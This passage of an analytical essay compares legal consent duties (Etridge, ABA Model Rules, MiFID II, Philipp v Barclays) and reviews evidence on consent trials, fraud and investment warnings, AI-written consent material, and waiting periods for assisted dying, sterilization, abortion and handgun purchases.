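The procedure also protects the bank. A bank that follows the steps and receives the solicitor's letter can ordinarily enforce the guarantee even if the solicitor advised the wife badly, and her remedy is to sue the solicitor. The exception is when the bank knew or ought to have known that something was wrong. The bank cannot tell from the letter whether the solicitor explained the guarantee carefully or just read it aloud.

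In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025), a couple borrowed jointly, but part of the money paid off the man's own debts. The Supreme Court confirmed that the *Etridge* rules still apply, and held that a lender must take the *Etridge* steps whenever more than a trivial part of a couple's joint loan pays off one partner's own debts.

### The American Bar Association's Model Rules

American lawyers have no equivalent script for most of their work. Most states have adopted the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, with their own changes. Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to explain a matter as far as is reasonably necessary for the client to make informed decisions about it. Rule 2.1 requires candid advice, which may cover moral, economic and social considerations as well as the law. According to the official comments, a lawyer usually need not give advice until the client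 asks for it. But if he knows that the client is planning something likely to have serious legal consequences for her, his duty to keep her informed may require him to offer advice anyway.

Under Rule 1.2, the client chooses the objectives, including whether to settle a civil case or plead guilty, and the lawyer consults the client about how to pursue them. According to commentary on the rule in Open Casebook's *Unit 4*, clients normally defer to the lawyer on technical and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and concern for third parties who might be harmed.

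The line between objectives and means is hard to draw, and the US Supreme Court has drawn it in different places. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), a man convicted of robbery wanted his court-appointed lawyer to include certain nonfrivolous arguments in his appeal. The lawyer left them out, and the court held that he was entitled to, since weak arguments distract judges from strong ones. Luban thinks this was an affront to the client's dignity, because the arguments were the client's account of why his conviction was wrong. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), a lawyer told the jury that his client was guilty of murder to try to avoid a death sentence, although the client insisted that he was innocent. The court held that maintaining innocence was an objective, and therefore the client's to choose.

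The law professor Marcy Strauss would let clients make more of these decisions by adopting medicine's model of informed consent. This would help a client such as Barnes, provided he could still overrule his lawyer after hearing the explanation. It would also require many more conversations about tactics, which some clients hire a lawyer to avoid.

When a client may be unable to make a decision well, Rule 1.14 tells the lawyer to keep the relationship as normal as he reasonably can. He may take protective action only if he reasonably believes that the client's capacity is diminished, that she risks substantial harm unless he acts, and that she cannot adequately act in her own interest. He might then consult her family or, in an appropriate case, ask a court to appoint a guardian. The comments to the rule suggest factors to consider when judging capacity. Several concern how the client thinks,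 such as whether she can explain her reasoning and whether the decision fits her long-standing values. Another is the substantive fairness of the decision, which lets the lawyer count a bad bargain as evidence against the client's capacity, much as the critics of risk-relative standards fear.

A lawyer can respect a client's decision without always having to carry it out. Rule 1.16 lets him withdraw if she insists on a course that he finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with, although a court may order him to stay. While he remains her lawyer, he may not quietly pursue a different aim.

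### Investment advice and orders without advice

European financial law most closely fits the case of the woman with the savings. Under MiFID II, a directive that has applied since 2018, the questions a firm must ask depend on the service it provides.

A firm that gives a client personal investment advice must first test suitability by asking about her knowledge and experience, her finances, how much she could afford to lose, her goals and how much risk she will tolerate. It may then recommend only investments that suit her, and if she won't supply the information, it may not recommend anything. An adviser who learned that a client was investing all her savings could hardly recommend putting them into one company. But the test limits only what he may recommend, so it does not prevent her from buying the shares against his advice.

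If a client places an order without advice, the firm may have to carry out an appropriateness test, which covers only her knowledge and experience of that type of product. If she wants a complicated derivative and has never traded one, the firm must warn her that it considers the product inappropriate for her. The warning can use standard wording. She may then ask to proceed, and the firm may agree or refuse. It must record the warning, her request and whether it agreed.

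Ordinary shares listed on a regulated market usually count as non-complex. If a client orders them on her own initiative, the firm may skip the appropriateness test, provided it tells her clearly that it is not checking whether they are appropriate for her. She could put everything she owns into one company through an online broker without anyone asking whether she knows that it could fail. The rules treat the shares as simple because their terms are easy to understand, but the danger to her comes from owning nothing else. Even the full appropriateness test would not reveal this danger, since it doesn't cover how much of her wealth is at stake.

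The European Commission proposed changes to both tests in 2023 as part of a wider reform of retail investment. Under the existing rules, clients who ask for advice accept questions about their lives, while those who only want to trade keep their privacy but bear more of the risk.

### A bank with a clear payment instruction

A bank has even less duty to ask whether a customer's payment is wise. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had convinced Mrs Philipp and her husband that they were helping an official investigation and needed to move their money to keep it safe. She instructed Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her to check that she had made the request and wanted to go ahead, and she confirmed both. She lost the money and sued, arguing that the bank should have recognised the signs of fraud and held the payments.

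The Supreme Court rejected that argument. Lord Leggatt held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions promptly, and that it need not consider whether they are wise. If an instruction is clear and the customer gave it herself, the bank has nothing to investigate and will normally break its contract if it refuses. Earlier cases had required banks to hold payments when there were reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but those cases involved an agent, such as a company director, who might be stealing from the customer. The bank then has reason to doubt that the instruction comes from the customer. Mrs Philipp could still pursue a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

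The judgment allows a clarifying question when an instruction is ambiguous, but Mrs Philipp's instruction was clear. She knew the amount and the destination. She was mistaken about the purpose, so on Feinberg's thick description she did not voluntarily give her savings to thieves. The telephone call could not reveal this because the bank asked only whether she wanted to make the payment, and she did.

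The court was interpreting an ordinary banking contract, and other rules can change what such a contract requires. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud up to a set limit, and banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for a few days. The reimbursement scheme covers only transfers within the United Kingdom, so it would not have helped Mrs Philipp, whose money went abroad.

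### Comparing the duties

| Situation | What the adviser must ask or tell | What this establishes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor recommending treatment (UK) | Material risks and reasonable alternatives | That the doctor took care to make the patient aware | The patient, though she can't demand treatment the doctor thinks inappropriate |
| Doubts about capacity (England and Wales) | Whether the person can understand, retain, weigh and communicate | Ability to make this decision | The person, if she has capacity |
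| Wife guaranteeing her husband's debts (England and Wales) | Risks and choices, at a private meeting | That a solicitor explained them and she agreed | The wife; the solicitor declines only if she is grievously wronged |
| Lawyer and client (ABA Model Rules) | Enough for informed decisions, with candid advice | Nothing specific, since there is no set test | The client, on objectives; the lawyer may sometimes withdraw |
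| Investment advice (EU) | Knowledge, finances, aims and tolerance of risk | Whether the recommendation suits the client | The client, but the firm may recommend only what is suitable |
| Complex product without advice (EU) | Knowledge and experience, with a warning if they fall short | That the firm gave a warning | The client may ask to proceed; the firm may refuse |
| Clear payment instruction (UK case law) | Nothing about its wisdom | Only that the customer gave the instruction | The customer; the bank must normally pay |

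Only the capacity test requires anyone to examine the person's own thinking, and it tests only the ability to understand. A patient who is able to understand an operation may not have understood it if nobody explained it properly. The medical duty and the *Etridge* meeting are both meant to produce actual understanding, but a doctor or solicitor who takes reasonable care has complied even if the listener took in very little. The appropriateness warning requires less, since a firm can comply without finding out whether the client has read it.

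The rules also don't get steadily stricter as the stakes rise. Mrs Philipp could transfer £700,000 after a short call, while a wife who guarantees a much smaller loan gets a private meeting with a solicitor. The main difference is the relationship. A husband has an obvious opportunity to press his wife, and lenders can see that risk from the transaction itself, whereas a bank that processes millions of payments usually sees only an amount and an account number.

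Legal rules are useful evidence about good practice because many people have had to work with them. The *Etridge* list came out of disputes over what wives had not been told, and it is specific enough for advisers in other fields to borrow. When critics called the *Montgomery* duty impractical, the justices could reply that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had long given similar guidance and that other countries had had such rules for years. This makes it likely that doctors can hold the conversations the duty requires. Trials are needed to find out whether patients understand more as a result.

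Rules are much weaker evidence about what an adviser morally ought to do. Two courts found that Dr McLellan had done nothing wrong by keeping quiet, while a third found that the same conduct had denied her patient a choice that was the patient's to make. Judges also have to decide who should bear a loss, which is a different question from how one person should treat another. In *Philipp*, the court held that Barclays' contract with Mrs Philipp did not require it to ask her further questions, but a cashier who suspected fraud might still have had good moral reason to ask why she was sending her savings to a stranger.

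## Trials of warnings, disclosure and tests of understanding

A legal duty to explain is based on the assumption that people understand more after an explanation, and trials can test this. Researchers usually assign people at random to an ordinary consent process or an altered one, then ask both groups the same questions about what they have agreed to. Most of these trials involve patients and research volunteers. Regulators and economists have since used the same method to study warnings about fraud and risky investments.

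### Forms, videos and conversations

In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed 42 trials of ways to help research volunteers understand the studies they were joining. They concluded that having someone spend more time talking to each volunteer was the best method available. In 2020, Johanna Glaser and colleagues reviewed 60 attempts to improve understanding among patients consenting to medical and surgical procedures. The table shows how many in each review produced a statistically significant improvement.

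| Method | Research volunteers (Flory and Emanuel) | Patients (Glaser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten forms and other written material | 6 of 15 | 6 of 14 |
| Video and other multimedia | 3 of 12 | 15 of 27 |
| Interactive computer programs | – | 11 of 13 |
| Longer discussion | 3 of 5 | – |
| Quiz with feedback, or teach-back | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

These counts show how often a method worked but not how much it helped, since a large trial can detect an improvement too small to matter. Flory and Emanuel also distrusted the quizzes' perfect record, because volunteers who had just gone over the answers might have memorised them.

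In teach-back, the doctor explains the operation and asks the patient to describe it in her own words. The doctor explains again anything she gets wrong and asks her to try once more. This can uncover mistakes that she would otherwise hide, perhaps unknowingly, by saying "yes, I understand". *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* found few trials in surgery, though interactive methods with feedback or teach-back seemed to work better than the alternatives. Doctors don't use teach-back much. In a 2021 survey of American hospital trainees cited in the review, only 17 per cent said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

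The evidence on written forms is harder to interpret, because a "better" form may be shorter, simpler or more complete. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) compared 54 interventions from randomized trials and ranked improved forms and longer discussions as the most effective, a more favourable view of improved forms than Flory and Emanuel's. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes one trial in which people remembered more from a shortened form, written at roughly a ninth-grade reading level, than from a standard twelfth-grade one. In another, a sixth-grade form did better than a standard form that needed a university education, but this mostly shows how bad the standard form was.

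Giving people more information can help too, but it may also change what they decide. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises 14 systematic reviews. One of them, from 1998, found that people who received more information were generally more aware that they were joining a research study and could withdraw. But consent rates tended to be lower when people had more information and more time to reflect. We can't tell from the consent rate alone whether some people declined because they had learned something that mattered to them or because a long list of side effects had worn them out.

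Feinberg required his would-be heroin user to fully grasp the danger, and good answers to a quiz don't prove that someone has. Asking people to explain the risk in their own words (teach-back) gives better evidence than a multiple-choice test, but people can paraphrase things they don't believe.

### Consent material written or explained by AI

*Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in medical consent. Most tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now years old, so the reported error rates may be out of date.

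Only a few of the studies were randomized trials with patients, and they measured different things:

- Patients who could ask GPT-3 about coronary angiography understood its risks better than patients who had only a doctor's explanation. Both groups were about equally satisfied.
- Men who talked to ChatGPT before a vasectomy consultation seemed to their doctors to understand more, with an average rating of 8.8 against 6.7. Their consultations were also about three minutes shorter.
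- Knee-replacement patients who used ChatGPT were less anxious after giving consent, scoring 10.5 on an anxiety scale against 12.8 for the others.

The angiography trial offers the best evidence of understanding. A doctor's impression is less reliable, especially since the patients knew which group they were in. Lower anxiety may be welcome, but a patient could feel calmer because the chatbot had made the operation sound safer than it was. *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan et al., 2025) also included only patients who completed the surgery and all the questionnaires, so anyone who talked to ChatGPT and then decided against the operation would be missing from the results.

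In other studies, experts looked for mistakes. They judged 31 per cent of the answers to 139 questions about spinal surgery too general and found serious medical errors in 1.3 per cent. At that rate, a patient who asked 20 questions would have about a 23 per cent chance of receiving at least one seriously wrong answer, if errors were independent. In an orthopaedic study, GPT-4 invented 37 per cent of the 27 references it gave.

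AI can make consent documents much easier to read, at least according to formulas based on word and sentence length. In one study it lowered the reading level of orthopaedic leaflets from eleventh grade to sixth grade. But AI leaflets about pain medicines were harder to read than the originals and more cheerful in tone. Simplifying can also remove useful content. When researchers asked ChatGPT to simplify its answers about ear, nose and throat conditions, the answers became 44 per cent more readable, but their quality score fell by 12 per cent.

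*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) describes a study of cancer-trial consent forms in which over 80 per cent of participants said GPT-4's summaries had improved their understanding. However, patients may not notice what a summary leaves out. GPT-4 made errors when it went beyond the text of the form. It also wrote multiple-choice questions to check comprehension, which mostly matched human annotations. Using the same model for both tasks is risky because if it omits a danger from the summary, it may also omit it from the quiz.

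### Agreeing without understanding

In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who understood a privacy policy decided differently from people who didn't. They asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents read the app's privacy policy in one of six formats, took a six-question quiz with a pass mark of five, and then decided whether to consent.

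Only 17 per cent of parents who saw the policy as plain text passed at the first attempt. Among those who also saw timed, illustrated slides, 42 per cent passed, but the researchers could not rule out chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Parents typically spent ten seconds on the plain version.

Three of the formats let parents consent regardless of their score. In these formats, 31 of the 32 parents who passed consented, as did 107 of the 110 who failed.

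The 107 agreements are poor evidence of informed consent, but they don't show that the parents chose wrongly. Almost everyone who understood the policy accepted it, so many of the others might have accepted it too if they had understood it. They would then be like the father who would cross an unsafe bridge to reach his child even if he knew the danger. The experiment can't confirm this, because the parents who understood may have differed from the rest in other ways, and none of the parents was signing up for a real service.

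In the other three formats, parents who failed reviewed the material and took the quiz again. Of the 113 who retook it, 75 improved their scores but only 29 passed. Parents in these formats could not consent without passing, so 84 of the 151 (56 per cent) were unable to agree. A test this strict would make most people who passed it better informed, but it would also turn away many who might have had good reason to say yes. In the format with the lowest first-attempt pass rate, 44 per cent of parents called the process a burden, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw plain text.

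Ma and colleagues may even have underestimated how burdensome such a test would be, because the people who finished their study may have been more patient than ordinary users. Of the 1,207 people who started, 914 did not finish. Most of them left near the beginning, so the quiz probably wasn't the reason.

### Telling correction from deterrence

Suppose 200 clients order a risky share, and 50 of them wrongly believe that the government guarantees its value. The firm adds a warning, and 40 clients cancel. If 36 of the 40 held the mistaken belief, the warning mainly corrected mistakes. But if the 40 were ten mistaken clients and 30 others, a fifth of each group, the warning probably just put people off.

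A check that corrects mistakes should change the decisions of misinformed people but not informed ones, whereas a check that deters people by being a nuisance will affect both. There will be exceptions, since a misinformed client may learn the truth and still want the shares, and an informed one may have sensible second thoughts. To look for this pattern, researchers need to know who was misinformed before the check. Most consent trials can't be used to identify them because participants are quizzed only afterwards. Experiments on payment fraud can, because the researchers decide which payments are fraudulent.

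In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) ran such an experiment with 8,958 British adults. The body that sets technical standards for open banking commissioned the work. Each participant used a simulated banking app to make or cancel three payments, for a new kitchen, a second-hand laptop and overdue tax. One of the three was fraudulent. The fraudulent version of each payment contained clues such as awkward wording or a suspicious email address.

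Participants lost the full amount of a payment if they paid a fraudster or cancelled a genuine payment, and earned half the amount if they made a genuine one. They stood to gain or lose real money, but very little of it, since £1,000 in the experiment was worth £1 and nobody could finish below zero.

The researchers compared an ordinary app with versions that added warnings or choices. Some versions added messages about how much the user could lose, some added buttons to cancel or postpone the payment or call the bank, and some added both. The researchers also built a targeted app, which asked extra questions and showed warnings mainly for suspicious payments. The last column subtracts the share of fraudulent payments that people made from the share of genuine ones, as a simple measure of how well they told the two apart.

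| Version of the app | Fraudulent payments made | Genuine payments made | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 57% | 35 points |
| Ordinary, with loss messages | 18% | 51% | 33 |
| Ordinary, with buttons | 10% | 43% | 33 |
| Ordinary, with both | 8% | 37% | 29 |
| Targeted | 23% | 65% | 42 |
| Targeted, with loss messages | 22% | 67% | 45 |
| Targeted, with buttons | 4% | 50% | 46 |
| Targeted, with both | 6% | 49% | 43 |

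The effect of adding loss messages to the ordinary app looks like deterrence, because the messages stopped slightly more genuine payments than fraudulent ones. The buttons more than halved fraudulent payments but also discouraged many genuine ones. They did more than inconvenience people, since they reduced fraudulent payments by a much larger proportion than genuine ones, but the difference between the two kinds of payment was no larger than before.

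The targeted app did not reduce fraud on its own, but people using it made more genuine payments. Akesson and colleagues suggest this was because it removed redundant warnings. If so, the warnings in the ordinary app had been deterring genuine payments while protecting very few people from fraud. Combining the targeted app with the buttons came closest to correcting mistakes, cutting payments to fraudsters by 18 percentage points and genuine payments by seven.

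The buttons gave participants who had doubts an easy way to stop, but no new information about the payment. Participants had already seen the clues. So a check can prevent a mistake without improving anyone's understanding, and a quiz about fraud might not have detected the benefit.

A bank couldn't assume the same trade-off between preventing fraud and losing genuine payments, because a third of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent and the effects stayed the same, the best version would make customers abandon about 390 genuine payments for every fraud it prevented. The real number would probably be lower, because the instructions had told participants that some payments might not be legitimate, which the researchers think made them unusually suspicious.

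Education can also deter people without being a nuisance. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, showed 1,000 people in Kenya 12 text messages, some from fraudsters and some from banks or telephone companies. Halfway through, half of them received common tips, such as looking out for spelling mistakes and shortened links. This group then recognised about eight percentage points more of the scams than the control group, which identified 69 per cent. But they also recognised seven to nine points fewer of the genuine messages, and they were not clearly better at telling the two apart.

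The tips made people more suspicious in general and more confident in their answers. Paying half the participants for correct answers made no difference. The banks were partly responsible for the errors, because some of their genuine messages contained features that the tips warned about.

None of the participants in these experiments had a fraudster talking to them. Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* describes a Lloyds customer who spent an hour on the phone with a criminal who persuaded her that someone had hijacked her account. She noticed the bank's online fraud warning and paid anyway. She might have passed a quiz on the warning, but the criminal was on the line to explain it away. Similar problems arise without fraud. *RESPECT* (2026), a paper about a consent chatbot, notes that research volunteers may agree out of deference to authority or a wish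 to seem like model participants. They could understand the form and still feel unable to refuse.

### Investment warnings

Many investors do have mistaken beliefs to correct. Financial Planning Today's *High risk investment warnings may need strengthening* reports a survey by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, in which 45 per cent of people who chose their own investments did not know they might lose some money.

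*Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* describes how the FCA tried to improve the standard warning on such investments. The new versions said in bold text on a red background that people could lose all their money, and linked to a short explanation. Some also mentioned the pain of losing money or that few people buy such products. In the online experiment reported in the FCA's *Behaviourally informed risk warnings*, participants who saw the new warnings understood the risks better. They were also less likely to recommend the investment to a friend, and those who did recommend it suggested putting in less.

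The better understanding is good evidence for the new wording. The change in recommendations is harder to judge, because the friend was imaginary and the experiment did not establish how much the friend should invest. Participants may have corrected an underestimate of the risk, or the red box may have scared them away from an investment that would have suited the friend. Even if the new recommendation was wiser, that would not make it more voluntary, since people can make a prudent decision out of fear.

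The FCA also tested the process in which people certify that they are eligible to buy high-risk investments. Delias, Farghly and colleagues report in *Improving outcomes for consumers considering investing in high-risk investments* that fewer people certified themselves as eligible after the FCA added decision points. Researchers could apply the test for correction by checking participants' actual circumstances. If the people who dropped out were mostly ineligible, the new steps corrected a mistake, but if eligible people dropped out just as often, the steps mainly made the form more tiresome.

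The Central Bank of Ireland has found similar gains in understanding. In *Mitigating Vulnerability*, Us-Salam (2025) tested different warnings on simulated promotions for shares and crypto assets. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto investors need more detailed warnings about risks involved* (2025), specific warnings combined with information about price swings helped the investors most at risk, who tended to be younger and less experienced. Like the FCA's participants, the participants were responding to a simulation and had no savings at risk.

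Stronger warnings could do harm if they deter people from ordinary investments that would suit them. The *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024) from TISA, a British trade body for the savings industry, argues that current warnings on mainstream investments do not serve all consumers well. TISA's members benefit when people invest, but the report says that further research is needed to establish whether its findings hold in real life.

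A warning about one product can also change what people think of another. Participants who saw the FCA's new warnings on high-risk investments later rated ordinary shares as less risky. The woman with the savings might believe a warning that she could lose everything on crypto assets, and then feel safer putting all her money into one company's shares.

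## Waiting periods and what people do after them

The woman with the savings can click past a warning, but a week's delay makes her wait even if she understands the risk perfectly. This makes delay the consent check closest to coercion. Feinberg allowed others to step in temporarily to find out whether a dangerous choice is voluntary, so a soft paternalist can defend a delay only if it helps to answer that question.

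A client who asks for the same shares a week later was probably not drunk or acting on impulse the first time. But if she believed that the government guaranteed their value, she probably still does, and if her brother was pressing her to buy, he has had another week to do so.

A client who never comes back after a waiting period may have changed her mind about the purchase, but she may also have fallen ill, gone to another broker, or found that the price had risen. To judge a waiting period, we need to know why people dropped out and how many would have dropped out without it.

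### Assisted dying

Oregon lets terminally ill adults obtain lethal drugs to take themselves. A patient must make two spoken requests at least 15 days apart and sign a written request in front of two witnesses. In *Opening statement*, Jeanne (2023) told Irish legislators on behalf of Oregon's health authority that the law's procedures are meant to protect patients from abuse. The witnesses may notice a relative bullying the patient, but the 15-day wait is better at screening out requests made during a bad week.

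Since 2020, Oregon has exempted patients from the waiting period if their doctors expect them to die within 15 days of the first request. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 193 of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025 (30 per cent) had an exemption. If their doctors were right, all 193 would have died before the end of a waiting period that allowed no exemptions. The state publishes no count of patients who die or lose capacity while waiting, because its figures cover only people who received prescriptions.

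The same figures show that people who repeat a request do not always act on it. At least 100 of the 637 patients never took the drugs and died of natural causes, and the authority did not yet know whether another 179 had taken them. Some of the 100 may have changed their minds, while others may have wanted the drugs only in case their suffering became unbearable. Doctors referred just two patients for a psychological or psychiatric evaluation, so for nearly everyone, the assessment of capacity was left to the two physicians who must assess each patient.

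Oregon Right to Life, which opposes the law, notes that the share of patients with exemptions rose from 20 per cent in 2020 to 29 per cent in 2024. It also objected to a bill that would have cut the wait to 48 hours. The rise could mean that doctors grant exemptions too readily, or that more patients ask late in their illness. Washington State has cut its wait from 15 days to seven. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops complains in *Assisted Suicide States Safeguards* that campaigners once promoted the rules they later called barriers. Compassion & Choices, which supports assisted dying, says that access has increased where states shortened waits, dropped residency requirements and let nurses prescribe. Its claim groups these changes together, so it doesn't show what the shorter waits achieved.

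Canada's 2016 law on assisted dying made patients wait ten clear days after signing a request. In 2021, Parliament removed this reflection period for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, partly because it prolonged the suffering of people who had already thought hard about the decision. Parliament also let these patients arrange in advance to receive help to die if they lost capacity before their chosen date. For people who were not near death, it required at least 90 days for assessment, which doctors may shorten if the patient is about to lose capacity. This gives doctors time to investigate the patient's condition and discuss ways to relieve her suffering, so they can learn more than whether she still wants to die.

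The newest American laws set different waiting periods. Delaware's law, which took effect in January 2026, kept a 15-day wait between oral requests, while Illinois chose five days. New York requires five days between when the prescription is written and when it is filled, and also requires a mental health evaluation for every patient.

### Sterilization paid for by Medicaid

Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, normally pays for sterilization only if the patient signed a consent form at least 30 days beforehand. *When Safeguards Hinder Access* traces the rule to the forced sterilization of poor women, particularly in the South. The government introduced a 72-hour wait in 1976 and extended it to 30 days in 1978.

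The rule arguably detects pressure better than most waiting periods do. A woman whose doctor pressures her to sign a form during labour can go home and reconsider away from the doctor. The wait would help much less if the pressure came from her husband.

Women with private insurance do not face the federal wait. *Medicaid and Fulfillment of Postpartum Permanent Contraception Requests* compared how often Medicaid patients and privately insured patients got the postpartum sterilization they had requested. Healio (2023) reports that 54.1 per cent of Medicaid patients had been sterilized within six weeks of delivery, against 71.4 per cent of privately insured patients. After adjusting for age, number of previous births, race and other differences, the study found that the odds of sterilization by then were still 43 per cent higher with private insurance.

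The waiting period explains only part of that gap. Among 980 Medicaid patients who did not get the operation, a quarter had signed the form but had not yet waited long enough. Another 32.6 per cent had no signed form when they gave birth, some perhaps because they had decided too late for signing to help. The other 42.2 per cent had valid forms but did not have the operation for other reasons, such as a shortage of operating rooms or a change of mind.

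A simulation based on 2,076 patients suggests that abolishing the wait for sterilization would have a much larger effect than shortening it, even to one day. Under the 30-day rule, 61 per cent were sterilized within a year of delivery. In the simulation, this rose to 62.9 per cent with a 15-day wait, 64.5 per cent with a one-day wait and 75 per cent with no wait. Even a one-day wait apparently makes many women miss the chance to have the operation while they are still in hospital. The simulation doesn't show how many of the additional women would later have regretted it.

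An essay described in The Hastings Center's *After Roe* calls Medicaid's waiting period for sterilization "clinically and ethically unjustifiable", arguing that it adds to structural injustice and does little to make doctors discuss the decision properly. *Postpartum Patient Perspectives on the US Medicaid Waiting Period for Permanent Contraception* (2025) reports interviews with 81 people who had wanted sterilization when they left hospital after giving birth. Some valued the wait as protection against coercion and regret, while others said it interfered with their autonomy and gave them unwanted doubts.

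### Utah's 72 hours

In 2012, Utah began requiring women to attend an information visit in person at least 72 hours before an abortion. The state legislator Steve Eliason said in KQED's *Study* that the aim was to give women in a difficult position enough time to consider the facts. He also predicted that the law would lead to "multiple extra kindergarten classes". Someone who supports the wait to protect fetuses has a reason that isn't paternalistic towards the woman, and will measure its success differently.

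For *Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016) enrolled 500 women at their information visits and interviewed 309 of them three weeks later. By then, 86 per cent had had an abortion and 8 per cent no longer wanted one. The rest had mostly miscarried, discovered that they weren't pregnant or were still seeking an abortion. The wait had pushed one woman past her clinic's gestational limit.

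Many of the 8 per cent had arrived undecided or wanting the baby, although Gayle Ruzicka, president of the conservative Utah Eagle Forum, pointed to them as women who had changed their minds (KUER, 2016). Roberts and colleagues looked at 27 women who no longer wanted an abortion, were still deciding or had passed the limit for having one. At the first visit, before hearing the state's information, 11 of them had said they would prefer to have the baby. The other 16, about 5 per cent of those interviewed, had preferred an abortion at the start.

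Even those 16 can't all count as people the wait helped. In earlier research at clinics with little or no waiting period, 2 to 7 per cent of women who came for an abortion did not have one, for various reasons. One Utah woman said that her boyfriend had sorted himself out. If she continued the pregnancy for that reason, her circumstances had changed, and her first decision may not have been rash.

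The 72 hours became about eight days, mostly because clinics had no earlier appointments. The extra visit cost women an average of $44, and 6 per cent had to tell somebody, such as an employer or relative, about their plans to attend it. In a separate study by Jessica Sanders and colleagues, reported in George Washington University's *New in Women's Health Issues* (2016), nearly two-thirds of women who had abortions in Utah said the requirement had affected them badly.

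In *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty?*, Roberts, Belusa and Turok (2017) report that three-quarters of the women they studied said the wait had not changed how certain they were about having an abortion. Another 17 per cent said it had made them more certain, and 8 per cent said less. A third of the women who had been highly conflicted at the first visit became less certain, compared with 4 per cent of those with little conflict. Roberts, Belusa and Turok conclude that clinics should encourage uncertain women to take more time instead of making everyone wait.

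The proposal is sensible, but it would miss more people than the percentages suggest. Few women were highly conflicted and many had little conflict, so if the women interviewed resembled the full sample, only about eight of the 24 who became less certain had been highly conflicted. However, the women who became less certain did not necessarily change their decision, and a clinic could still offer more time to anyone who wanted it.

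The study has no comparison group from before the law, so it can't show how many of these women would have made the same choice without the wait. More than a third of the participants fell out of contact. Those who were interviewed had to recall how their certainty had changed, often after they knew how the decision had turned out.

### Handguns and suicide

Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before collecting the weapon. The federal Brady Act imposed a five-day wait on 19 more states between 1994 and 1998 to give officials time to check buyers' backgrounds. Supporters now also argue that these waits allow anger or a suicidal crisis to pass.

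A handgun waiting period differs from the other checks because a buyer who plans to kill himself asks only for a gun, so nobody asks him whether he is sure about his plan. If he collects the gun a week later, we know that he still wants it but little about why he first wanted it. The delay may still have saved his life.

Researchers can't easily run a randomized trial of a waiting-period law for guns, so they compare changes in different states. If gun suicides fall by 10 per cent in states that introduce a wait and by 4 per cent elsewhere, researchers attribute roughly six percentage points of the fall to the law. This assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have changed in the same way.

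Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used this method on state data from 1970 to 2014 and estimated that waits reduced gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent. For the years around the Brady Act alone, the estimate was 6 per cent. But the result for the full period did not hold up when they allowed each state to follow its own trend, and some of their models suggested that a number of people had used other methods of suicide instead.

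Arnold and Priestley (2025), in *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, found that waits were associated with about 5 per cent fewer gun suicides and 2 per cent fewer suicides overall. But they found no statistically significant reduction in counties within 50 miles of a state without a wait, where buyers can avoid the delay by driving across the border. This is good evidence that the delay itself matters, because anything else that made states with waits safer should also have helped people near the border.

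The largest recent estimate is less convincing. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, studied county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that waits reduced gun suicides by 12 per cent, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people. The August 2025 version of an earlier paper with the same title, by Hadah and Compta (2021), used a different statistical method on the same years and estimated a reduction of about 7 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

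The results for particular groups are also odd. Hadah and colleagues report that gun suicides fell by 14.4 per 100,000 among white people, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.92 per 100,000 in the whole population when most of that population was white. They also found that when states repealed their waits, gun suicides rose by 4.5 per cent but other suicides rose by 12.6 per cent. A law about buying guns should not affect other suicides more than gun suicides, so something else had probably changed in those states.

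Another study, by Maple Goh and colleagues, found that firearm suicide rates were 13 per cent lower in states with waits. Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry May Prevent* notes that the study was cross-sectional, so it could not establish that the waits were the cause. States with waits may also differ in other important ways, such as how many households own a gun, which RAND (2026) reports is associated with 60 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between states.

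Together, the studies make it likely that handgun waiting periods prevent some suicides, but they don't establish how many. Their findings on homicide differ more. Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent, while Griffin Edwards and colleagues found no reduction, according to UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*.

The main objection to waiting periods is that most buyers are not in crisis. A woman whose former partner is threatening her may want a gun immediately for protection, and a few days' delay could matter as much to her as to a suicidal buyer. A wait also doesn't keep a gun from someone who already has one at home, so there is a case for exempting existing owners from a rule meant to prevent suicide.

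### Holds that need a reason

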